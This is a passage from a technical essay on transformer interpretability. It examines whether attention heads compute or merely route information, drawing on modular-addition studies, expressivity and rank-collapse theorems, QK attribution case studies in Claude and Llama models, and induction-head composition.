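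Zhong and colleagues then trained models with mixtures of a learned and a constant pattern. As the share of the learned pattern grew, the models switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider models needed a larger share before they switched. This fits their account, since a wider model has a more capable MLP layer, while each attention weight is still a single number. But in one exception, found after several tries, a very wide transformer with ordinary attention produced a Pizza (gradient symmetricity 0.995, distance irrelevance 0.156). By these measures, the model did not multiply with its attention pattern, although it could have.

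Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go much further and argue that both kinds of transformer use the same method. They looked at what the neurons of the first MLP layer receive from attention. Each neuron's input is approximately

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi'),$$

where the offsets $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are constants for that neuron. This is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, with no product. They proved that if the two offsets are equal in every neuron, the inputs for one frequency form a flat disc, which is the set of midpoints in the Pizza. If the offsets are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock would produce a circle, which cannot occur under these conditions.

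They found the disc in both. In the models that Zhong and colleagues published, two dimensions account for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, for both the supposed Clock and the Pizza. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On their measure of difference, the two kinds of transformer were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from a network that receives the two vectors side by side and learns a torus. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

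This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, partly because it includes the original models. It also suggests another reading of the old measurements. Gradient symmetricity can fall because the two offsets in a neuron differ, even if nothing multiplies the two numbers.

The transformers differ more than the reply suggests, however. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over all possible inputs, it didn't always distinguish the two kinds, but their distributions were 0.775 apart, a difference labelled very strong in the paper's table. They also report that a few neurons in the models with learnable attention receive an additional term that depends on the sum $a+b$, as a product would provide. They describe attention in these models as a weak nonlinearity. So the learned patterns probably do some multiplying, but the MLP layer provides most of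 the nonlinearity.

Researchers have not settled on this view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still presents Clock and Pizza as two different solutions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard model as a Clock, though in its account the attention and MLP layers jointly combine the angles.

The dispute matters for the slogan because it shows how easily people can mistake a claim about what attention heads can compute for a finding about what trained heads do. Heads can multiply, and the task seems to require multiplication, but researchers who assumed that trained heads multiply may have misread their own models.

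### What one attention layer can represent

In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which functions with a yes-or-no output a single attention layer can compute. Modular addition also motivated their work. In a transformer trained on that task, a linear readout could recover parity (whether a number is odd or even) almost perfectly from all the heads together, but barely from any single head.

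In their setup, the text is a row of $n$ bits, $x = (x_1,\dots,x_n)$, followed by a final token that is always the same. The heads attend from this token, there is no MLP layer, and the answer is yes if a weighted sum of the layer's output exceeds a threshold. Their main theorem states that the possible scores, measured relative to the threshold, are exactly those of the form

$$c + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{u_h\cdot x + b_h}{w_h\cdot x + d_h},$$

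with one fraction for each of the $H$ heads. Every denominator must be positive. The entries of $w_h$ must be all positive, all negative or all zero, and if they are all zero, the same rule applies to $u_h$.

The numerator sums each position's value multiplied by its unnormalised weight $e^{s}$, and the denominator sums the weights alone. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so its position can contribute only two different amounts to either sum. A contribution with one value at 0 and another at 1 is a linear function of the bit.

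A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the theorem and its proof in a run of about nine and a half hours, and the proof checker Lean verified the results.

The theorem shows what a varying pattern adds to one head. If the pattern is frozen, switching on any bit changes the head's output in the same direction, because every position shares one OV circuit. Such a head cannot calculate $x_1 - x_2$, but an ordinary head can. In the paper's construction, a position has an unnormalised weight of 4 if its bit is on and 1 if it is off, and the final token has a weight of 1. The values are $+2$ at the first position, $-2$ at the second and 0 at the final token, whatever the bits are.

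| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Unnormalised weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | $(2-2)/3 = 0$ |
| 1 | 0 | 4, 1, 1 | $(8-2)/6 = 1$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 4, 1 | $(2-8)/6 = -1$ |
| 1 | 1 | 4, 4, 1 | $(8-8)/9 = 0$ |

The values in this head contain no information about the bits. All the information about the bits in the output comes from the pattern, and if the pattern is frozen, the output never changes. The pattern can therefore carry information of its own, as well as set how much of each value gets through.

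One head is still quite limited in this setup. Its answer is yes when $c + N/D$ is positive, where $N$ is the numerator and $D$ the denominator. Because $D$ is positive, this is the same as asking whether $cD + N$ is positive, and that is a linear function of the bits. A single head can therefore only take a weighted vote, which is not enough for XOR. (The head in the previous section that multiplied two bits had an advantage, because it found both at one position. Here they are at separate positions, and the token that attends contains neither.)

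Two heads are enough for XOR. With $k$ bits on, the theorem allows one head to contribute $14/(2+k)$ and another to contribute $-6/(1+k)$. The total is 1 when no bits are on, about 1.67 when one is on and 1.5 when both are on, so it exceeds a threshold of 1.6 only when exactly one bit is on. As $k$ increases, the first head's contribution steadily falls and the second's steadily rises, but their sum rises and then falls.

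Viswanathan and colleagues proved that, for questions that depend only on how many bits are on, the number of heads required equals the number of times the answer changes as the count goes from 0 to $n$. A majority vote therefore needs one head, since its answer changes once, while parity needs $n$ because its answer changes at every step. One layer can answer any yes-or-no question about $n$ bits with at most $2^n - 1$ heads. The theorem doesn't limit the model's width or the precision of its numbers.

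### Universal approximation without MLP layers

Other proofs extend this from bits to continuous functions. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that two attention layers, each preceded by linear maps, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences to any desired accuracy, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded region.

The proof makes attention behave like an activation function. Suppose a head should output a number $z$, but clipped so that it never goes below 0 or above 1. The construction stores a list of anchors, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and gives the anchor $L_k$ a score proportional to

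$$2zL_k - L_k^2 .$$

This score is $-(z-L_k)^2$ without the term $-z^2$, which is the same for every anchor and so doesn't affect the softmax. The nearest anchor gets the highest score, and its value is the anchor itself. If $z$ is 0.6 and the scores are multiplied by 400, the anchor 0.5 gets 99.3% of the weight. If $z$ is 1.7, nearly all the weight goes to the anchor 1. More anchors and a larger multiplier make the result as accurate as required. Clipped functions of this kind can replace ReLU neurons, and the first layer uses them to build detectors for different regions of the input. The second layer picks the stored answer for the region that contains the text.

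In *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) need only one layer with a single head. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells with centres $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and store the correct output for each centre as a value. If $\tilde{x}$ is the entire input written as one long vector, cell $j$ gets a score proportional to $v_j\cdot\tilde{x} - \tfrac12\lVert v_j\rVert^2$, which is highest for the cell whose centre is nearest to $\tilde{x}$. The softmax then selects that cell's stored output.

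This does not contradict the finding that one head can only take a weighted vote, because the two models differ in the linear layer before the head. In the model of Viswanathan and colleagues, each position's score depends only on its own bit. Liu and colleagues use a linear layer that mixes positions, so each cell's score can depend on the whole input. A standard transformer has no such layer outside attention. In Liu and colleagues' proof, a fixed linear layer moves the information between positions, and the attention head does the nonlinear computation.

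The construction is also enormous. For a text of 10 tokens with 10 numbers each, dividing every number's range into 10 steps gives $10^{100}$ cells. Liu and colleagues show that far fewer are needed if the inputs occupy only a small part of the space. They acknowledge that ordinary training may not find the weights their proof describes.

Training experiments suggest that MLP layers remain useful. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), from the company Cactus Compute, compared language models with and without MLP layers, at sizes up to 87 million parameters. With the same number of layers, the standard models were better by 0.47 nats, so they typically gave the correct next token about 1.6 times as much probability. With the same amount of training computation, the gap was 0.26 nats, or a factor of 1.3. The attention-only models were better at answers found in the context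 and worse at answers that had to come from the weights. This suggests that MLP layers store knowledge more efficiently, but it doesn't show that the attention layers in either kind of model only move information.

### Rank collapse

An older theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, without MLP layers or skip connections. A skip connection adds a layer's output to the existing stream instead of replacing it. They proved that in such a network, under certain conditions, the vectors at all positions quickly become identical. This is called rank collapse, because a table with identical rows has rank one.

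Let $r_0$ measure how far the input vectors are from being identical, and $r_L$ the same after $L$ layers. The theorem states that

$$r_L \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} r_0^{\,3^L},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $\beta$ is a limit on the size of the weights. If the bracket is just below 1 and $r_0$ is 0.1, the difference is at most 0.001 after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three.

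Averaging tends to make vectors more alike, but repeated attention does this much faster than repeated averaging with fixed weights, because the attention pattern depends on the input. When the vectors at different positions are similar, their queries are too, so the positions attend to almost the same places in almost the same proportions. Each position then receives nearly the same average, which makes the next layer's patterns even more alike.

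The theorem is compatible with the universality proofs because it concerns different networks, so it doesn't show that attention can only blur its input or that other layers must do the computing. It guarantees a collapse only when the weights are small enough and the input vectors are already fairly similar, whereas the universality proofs multiply the scores by large numbers so that the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the highest ones. The collapse also develops as layers are stacked, and those proofs need only one or two layers.

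Real transformers have skip connections, which Dong and colleagues identify as the main protection against collapse. Skip connections let the original vectors pass through every layer unchanged, and the paper shows that with them, infinitely many weight settings avoid collapse at any depth. MLP layers help less, by slowing the collapse. *Force without transmission* (2026) produces the collapse in small transformers by weakening their skip connections.

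Later work has revised some details. According to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), Dong and colleagues were wrong to say that layer normalisation gives no protection against the collapse, since attention with normalisation can settle at any rank. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a result that skip connections may not prevent the collapse unless the weights are also large.

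Rank collapse is poor evidence that the MLP layers do the computing, because the skip connection does the most to prevent it, and the skip connection only passes on the vector it receives.

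## Whether matching queries to keys is computation

Each score that enters the softmax combines information from two tokens, the one that attends and the one it might attend to. A score could in principle depend on whether two names are the same, or whether a colour suits an object. Neither token alone contains the result of such a comparison, so a head that outputs it does more than select an item from the text.

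### The score as a sum over pairs of features

The query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, so we can combine them into one matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

This is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when the other is held fixed. Doubling one vector doubles the score, and doubling both multiplies it by four.

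Kamath and colleagues use this property to explain why a head attends where it does. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream to split each vector into features, which are directions that stand for recognisable things such as "yellow" or "first name". If $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $f_a(i)$ is its activity at position $i$, then

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\,u_a + c + e_i,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $e_i$ is whatever the features miss. Putting this into the score for both positions and multiplying out gives

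$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_b \;+\; \text{terms with } c \text{ or } e.$$

Each term in the double sum is the product of one query-side feature's activity, one key-side feature's activity, and a constant from the weights. The researchers call this decomposition QK attribution and list the terms in order of size. Suppose the constant for "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side is 2, including the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The pair adds 6 to the score if the activities are 3 and 1, and nothing if either feature is absent.

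*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the number of interactions is potentially quadratic, so 100 active features on each side would give 10,000 terms. But Kamath and colleagues often find that a few interpretable pairs stand out. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku has to repeat the name "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" on the query side interacts with "token after Mary" on the key side, and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles interacts with itself. The crossed pairs contribute little, so the head makes two separate matches and adds the results.

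### How a match becomes a fact

A query-key score affects the residual stream only through the attention pattern, but this is enough to signal a match. For example, a small hypothetical head could signal whether the current token has appeared earlier in the text.

The head gives an earlier token a score of 8 if it is the same as the current token and 0 if it differs. The start token, a marker at the beginning of every text, gets a score of 4 and has a value of zero. All other tokens share a single value, which the OV circuit turns into a vector meaning "match". The current token always matches itself, so the head must also use positional information to give the current position a very low score. The results below assume three earlier tokens besides the start token.

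| Earlier tokens | Unnormalised weight of the start token | Unnormalised weights of the others | Amount of "match" written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None matches | 54.6 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.05 |
| One matches | 54.6 | 2981, 1, 1 | 0.98 |
| Two match | 54.6 | 2981, 2981, 1 | 0.99 |

The head's output shows whether there is a match but not how many there are. Before the head runs, the vector at the second "John" in a text is the same, apart from its position, as it would be if no "John" had come before. The values are identical, so the answer can't have come from them either. If we freeze the attention pattern and replace the first "John" with "Peter", the head still writes 0.98 of "match".

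When the tokens are single bits, this equality test is the negation of XOR. Viswanathan and colleagues proved that one head can only take a weighted vote when the attending token contains none of the bits. That limit does not apply here because the attending token contains one of the two bits being compared.

These numbers work only for short texts. With 55 earlier tokens and no match, the mismatches together would get more weight than the start token, and the head would write about half of "match". With larger scores, such as 12 for the start token and 24 for a match, the output without a match stays below 0.01 even with a thousand tokens.

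The start token has the same role as the default token that Elhage and colleagues found in trained heads. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that heads in pretrained language models often attend to such a token until a trigger appears.

### Duplicate tokens, predicted words and line lengths

GPT-2 small has heads that resemble the invented one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Part of the task is to detect that "John" occurs twice. Two heads, called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. They also attend strongly to earlier copies of a token in random sequences, so the match doesn't depend on the sentence making sense.

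These heads seem to write the position of the earlier copy rather than just signal a match. Wang and colleagues tested this by substituting output from other sentences for the output of these heads and of two induction heads with a similar role. Altering the position signal greatly weakened the model's preference for the right name. Changing the repeated name while keeping its positions had less than a tenth of the effect. The first "John" held information about its own position, so part of what the heads write is copied. But neither token held the information that the name at that position is the same as the current one.

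Wang and colleagues did not check whether the QK circuit itself detects equal tokens. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) tested how general the behaviour is and identified three heads that respond to repeated words of many kinds. All three rank among the model's top four duplicate-token heads and attend to repeated words other than names 2.8 times as much as the other duplicate-token heads do. The paper likens them to Bloom filters, data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set and sometimes give false positives.

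*Copy Suppression* (2023) looked for query-key matching in the weights of a late head in GPT-2 small. When the model is about to repeat a word from the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the repetition less likely. The paper built a query from the output direction of each token in the vocabulary and scored it against the keys of all tokens. In 95.72% of cases, the highest-scoring key belonged to the token used to build the query. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might simply favour similar vectors, but a control experiment gave evidence against this.

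A head can also test for relations other than equality. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to compare the number of characters so far, which it represents at the current token, with the width of the line, which it represents at an earlier line break. A simplified version of its method places both numbers on a circle. If the count $n$ has the angle $n\theta$ and the width $k$ has the angle $k\theta$, the QK circuit can rotate the count by $\varepsilon\theta$ before taking the dot product, which gives

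$$\cos\big((k - n - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big).$$

The score is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. If the model stored each number as a length along a single direction, the score would be proportional to $kn$, which keeps growing and has no peak where the line is nearly full.

The real curves need more dimensions than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rotation. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's query and key matrices bring that similarity close to 1 where the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure. One head of this kind can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several with different offsets. These heads effectively subtract a number at one position from a number at another. When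 the researchers removed the directions that encode the characters remaining, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

### Checking a banana's colour

In the simplest case study from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

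When the colour word is "yellow", a feature for plausible properties of things becomes active at that word, and when it is "red", a feature for discordant statements becomes active instead. Both features get strong input from "banana", and differences between the input features do not explain the two outcomes. The difference is in the heads that carry the input, which are the concordance heads for "yellow" and the discordance heads for "red".

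QK attribution explained this by showing that, in the concordance heads, pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score and pairing red with banana lowers it. The signs are reversed in the discordance heads. Both sets of heads therefore test whether the colour suits the object, with the concordance heads signalling a match and the discordance heads a mismatch.

To check this, the researchers kept the word "yellow" in the prompt but changed the query-side input to these heads, suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that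 several checks may have to succeed before the model accepts a statement.

The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". They attend from "23" to the second number, and a feature for numbers five apart raises the concordance heads' score for "5" and lowers it for "6". Again, there was no clear sign that the model had first worked out the sum.

Kamath and colleagues cite similar results from other models. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models word problems with errors, such as one that states 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. They found "consistency heads" that attend from a digit of the conclusion to the corresponding digit of the stated sum when the two agree. When the stated sum and the conclusion were both 16, the models often missed the error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B caught it in about 12% of cases, although it could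 always calculate the sum correctly. Replacing the activations of six consistency heads with those from a text with mismatched numbers was enough to control whether it reported an error.

A linear probe could read the correct sum only from layers above the consistency heads, so these heads cannot be retrieving a judgment based on the correct sum. They compare the two numbers in the text. Feeding activity from layer 22 back into layer 1 raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-1.5B on matching errors by about 81 percentage points.

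### Fetching an answer that is already marked

In the multiple-choice case, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers "B". According to QK attribution, the heads that collect the answer attend to option B because a "correct answer" feature is already active there. This suggests that some of the logic comes before the choice of which answer to attend to, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had written of such questions that "all of the interesting logic" is in that choice. On the query side, the score depends partly on features for having to answer a multiple-choice question and partly on a constant that favours correct answers in any context.

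When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on B and added it to A or C, the model's choice shifted. Earlier layers have already compared 1945 with the question, and the QK circuit in these heads matches on the result of that comparison.

MLP layers may not have done the earlier work alone. The "correct answer" feature seems to combine features at the option "1945" with features at the question's words that represent the end of the war. Only attention can move information from the question to an option. Errors in the decomposition hid the details, so an earlier head may have made the comparison.

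Luger and colleagues later examined one of these heads on a broad range of text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also helps with labelling the sentiment of a text and with dialogues between two speakers. In each case, the QK circuit matches a position where the model is about to produce a certain kind of content to content of that kind that the model has marked as relevant, and the OV circuit copies the marked content. The marks are nearly orthogonal features in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues say that the QK circuit is "where the complexity lives", which is compatible with the model deciding elsewhere what is relevant.

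Freezing the patterns can't show on its own whether a head makes a comparison or fetches the result of one, because it would spoil both the banana answer and the multiple-choice answer after a change of wording. Word order is more helpful. A head can't attend to later words, so the vector at "banana" is the same whether the next words are "is yellow" or "is red", and it can't contain the result of the comparison. In the multiple-choice prompt, the options come after the question, so the model can mark the right one as it processes them.

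Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, placing the question either before or after a list. When the question, such as "find the fruit", comes after the list, certain heads in the middle layers have queries that encode what to look for and keys that encode what each item is. The researchers took these queries from a prompt about fruit and inserted them into one that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The model then chose the fruit in 86% of tests. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of tests. Disabling 79 of these heads, fewer than 2% of the total, reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, whereas disabling 79 random heads barely affected it.

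When the question comes first, inserting queries has almost no effect. The model seems to judge each item as it reads it and store a mark in the item's vector. In one experiment, researchers replaced the items' vectors so that only a wrong item carried the mark, and the model chose that item. The filter heads remain partly active when the question comes first, so the model both compares in the QK circuit and fetches marks it stored earlier. Which method dominates depends largely on the order of the text.

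### The argument that matching is computation

The case for calling a match a computation has four premises.

1. Whether two tokens match is a fact about the pair, which neither token's vector determines alone.
2. The head's output makes this fact readable at the receiving position.
3. The OV circuit could not have supplied it, because it transforms each source separately and never uses the query.
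4. A layer computes if it combines two inputs to make readable something that neither of them showed.

It follows that a head whose output indicates a match computes. For the invented head, the first three premises follow from the arithmetic. For trained heads, the first premise is an empirical claim. It seems true of the heads that check the banana's colour and false of the heads that look for a "correct answer" feature, because that feature is already at the source. The fourth premise is a choice about what "compute" means, though it is what people usually mean when they say that an MLP layer computes XOR.

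Someone might accept the first three premises and still say that choosing where to read is only routing. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes this view of heads that help a model find a word's opposite. It decomposes the heads' attention scores into query and key features, much as Kamath and colleagues do, and concludes that the heads "implement the routing step". This description fits filter heads fairly well, since they select one item from several and pass it on.

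It suits the banana case less well. The concordance and discordance heads both read from "banana" and write at the colour word, whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". Only which heads are active changes. Calling each head a valve on a fixed route doesn't distinguish it from a ReLU neuron, which can be described the same way.

Another objection is that earlier MLP layers prepared the features, so the real computation was finished before the head compared them. This is partly true. The keys in the *Copy Suppression* test had passed through the first MLP layer, and filter heads need item vectors that already contain each item's meaning. Filter heads work for fruit and for people's professions, but for rhymes the same experiment succeeded in only 4% of cases, presumably because the keys these heads read contain little information about sound.

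It is also unclear where the model stores the banana's colour. $W_{QK}$ could pair "banana" with "yellow" directly. Alternatively, an earlier layer could have added information about yellow to the vector at "banana", so that the head only has to check whether the two vectors are similar. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ lean positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. This means, roughly, that similar vectors get higher attention scores in concordance heads and lower scores in discordance heads. The finding fits the second possibility slightly better but doesn't rule out the first.

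In either case, the comparison has to happen somewhere. It can't have happened at "banana", which comes before the colour word. An earlier head could have brought "banana" to the colour word, and an MLP layer could have compared them there. But then the query side would probably depend on features representing the result of that comparison. The researchers instead found colour features on the query side, and changing them was enough to flip the answer. An MLP layer also relies on prepared inputs, since it can combine two words only after attention has brought them to one position.

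The QK circuit can also change the relation that earlier layers prepared. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends to the odd one out. Each of their 185 test sentences lists five cities as being in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In the residual stream, a country's vector is somewhat similar to those of its own cities, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for cities elsewhere, so the original similarity now reduces attention. On ordinary text, the head's behaviour was much less clear-cut, and the researchers think they have explained only part of it.

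### What QK attribution does not explain

QK attribution explains a position's score, but the softmax can reduce that position's weight when other positions' scores rise, even if its own score and list of feature pairs stay the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the competing scores by hand, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. A head could implement "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A higher scores. Luger and colleagues study one pair of positions at a time, and say that such logic "would be invisible to us".

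The terms for individual examples also don't establish a general rule. The line-width head also links the two halves of years such as 1776, and the attributions suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the attributions had not shown.

Some of the score remains unexplained even when the main features are known. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) isolates a feature by comparing query-key pairs that match in one respect with pairs that don't. In a small trained head whose task used two known features, swapping both between two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other. In the filter heads of Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the directions for categories such as fruit and animals moved only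 part of the attention, so these heads must also match on something else. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild whole attention patterns from simple features, each pairing one query direction with one key direction, but could not match the originals closely with a reasonable number of features.

The evidence that some heads make comparisons is therefore good in a few cases but limited overall. Kamath and colleagues tested the concordance heads on a handful of prompts in one model. They say more work is needed to learn which properties these heads can check and exactly what their OV circuits turn into a verdict. The results on filter heads and consistency heads extend the finding to other models, but also come from short, artificial tasks. None of this work estimates what share of a model's heads make comparisons in ordinary text.

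## Whether heads that steer other heads compute

A head takes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so what an earlier head wrote can enter a later head through any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-, K- and V-composition. Two heads joined by V-composition act like one head, but no single head's formula can express the result of Q- or K-composition. The claim that attention only moves information is hardest to defend in these two cases.

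### Moving what another head moved

Take a model with one head in each of two layers and no MLP layers, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the heads' OV matrices. The first head adds $(A_1 \otimes W_1)\,x$ to the stream. When the second head reads this contribution through its values, it adds

$$(A_2 \otimes W_2)(A_1 \otimes W_1)\,x = (A_2A_1 \otimes W_2W_1)\,x.$$

The right-hand side has the form of a single head's output. The entry of $A_2A_1$ for positions $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_k (A_2)_{ik}(A_1)_{kj}$, which multiplies the weights along each route from $j$ to $i$ through an intermediate position $k$ and sums the results. Each row of $A_2A_1$ still sums to one, no position draws on a later one, and $W_2W_1$ is a single matrix of rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head.

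If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. The researchers often saw previous-token heads but no heads that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do this. Two layers of 12 heads each contain 144 such pairs, so a model could use them for tasks too small to justify a whole head, such as carrying the tense of a nearby verb.

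V-composition is therefore consistent with the claim that attention only moves information. If one head with a given attention pattern only moves information, so do two such heads in a row.

### Changing where another head attends

Now suppose that the second head reads the first head's output through its queries or keys. Let $u_j = \sum_k (A_1)_{jk}W_1x_k$ be what the first head wrote at position $j$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the second head's score is

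$$(x_i+u_i)^{\top}W_{QK}(x_j+u_j) = x_i^{\top}W_{QK}x_j + u_i^{\top}W_{QK}x_j + x_i^{\top}W_{QK}u_j + u_i^{\top}W_{QK}u_j.$$

The second term is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the fourth is both at once. The softmax then exponentiates the whole sum, and the resulting weights multiply the values. No constant pair of matrices $A$ and $W$ can reproduce the result. The third term depends on three tokens (those at $i$ and $j$ and the one the first head moved to $j$), whereas a score in a one-layer model depends on only two.

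Elhage and colleagues call moving information the fundamental action of attention heads, but they do not extend that description to one head steering another, nor do they say that steering is computing. When they define the three kinds of composition, they write that movement combined with movement gives movement, but "attention heads affecting attention patterns is not reducible in this way".

### An induction head, step by step

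The best-known case of steering is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If "red fox" has appeared and "red" appears again, the head predicts "fox". The simplest version needs K-composition with a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Consider a text of five tokens: a start token, "red", "fox", "ran", "red". In the first layer, the query at each position encodes the previous position, the key encodes the current position, and the value is the current token. At "fox", for example, the query encodes position 2, so it matches the key at the first "red", and the head writes "red" into a separate part of the stream. Every position now holds its own token and the one before it.

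In the second layer, the query at the last position is its own token, "red". The key at each position is the *previous* token, which the first head put there, and the value is the position's own token. The table uses a score of 8 for a match, 4 for the start token and 0 otherwise.

| Position | Key (written by the first head) | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, start | start | 4 | 0.018 | close to zero |
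| 2, "red" | start | 0 | 0.0003 | "red" |
| 3, "fox" | "red" | 8 | 0.981 | "fox" |
| 4, "ran" | "fox" | 0 | 0.0003 | "ran" |
| 5, "red" | "ran" | 0 | 0.0003 | "red" |

The OV circuit copies "fox", which raises the logit for "fox". If we replace the first "red" with "blue", the key at position 3 becomes "blue" and nothing matches. The start token now gets 93% of the weight and "fox" gets 2%, although neither "fox" nor the last "red" has changed. The word at position 2 contributes almost nothing to the content of the output, but it determines where the second head attends. If that head's pattern had been frozen, replacing the word would not have changed the 0.981.

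When there is exactly one earlier match, the ideal answer at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[x_{j-1}=x_i]\;x_j,$$

where $x_j$ stands for the token at $j$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 only if the two tokens match. Each term multiplies a test on two tokens by a third token, so no linear function of the text gives this answer.

### What the trained models do

Elhage and colleagues found heads like this in a two-layer model without MLP layers. To test their explanation, they drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Such text is very unlike the training data, and knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help predict it. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. The weights were also consistent with the explanation. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both the K-composition term and the OV circuit were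 overwhelmingly positive, as one would expect of heads that match equal tokens and copy the token they attend to.

The researchers also measured how much the virtual heads contribute, by running the model repeatedly.

1. They ran it normally and recorded every attention pattern.
2. They ran it with those patterns imposed, saved each head's output, and added zeros to the stream instead. Only the direct path from each token to the prediction was left.
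3. They imposed the patterns again and added the outputs saved in the second run. Those outputs came from the original token vectors alone, so each head contributed, but no head moved what another had written.

The remaining difference from the full model is the effect of V-composition, and it was small. Elhage and colleagues warn that virtual heads may matter more in larger models. They also stress that the experiment doesn't test Q- or K-composition, because the recorded patterns already include their effects. Only V-composition amounts to more movement, and this model's induction heads depended on Q- or K-composition instead.

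One piece of the original evidence was wrong. To measure K-composition, the researchers multiplied the second head's $W_{QK}$ by the first head's $W_{OV}$ and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}.$$

The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Their published diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, and only through the keys. In a later correction, Chris Olah explained that their software had rearranged the matrix products to save time, which preserves eigenvalues but changes this norm. The corrected diagram shows more composition. The previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The error affected only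 this diagram, not the tests on random tokens or the ablation. The score is still in use, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) treats it as a general measure of how strongly two heads interact.

In models trained on ordinary text, even the idea of a single "previous-token head" may be a simplification. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found that several heads share the work of attending to the previous token in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

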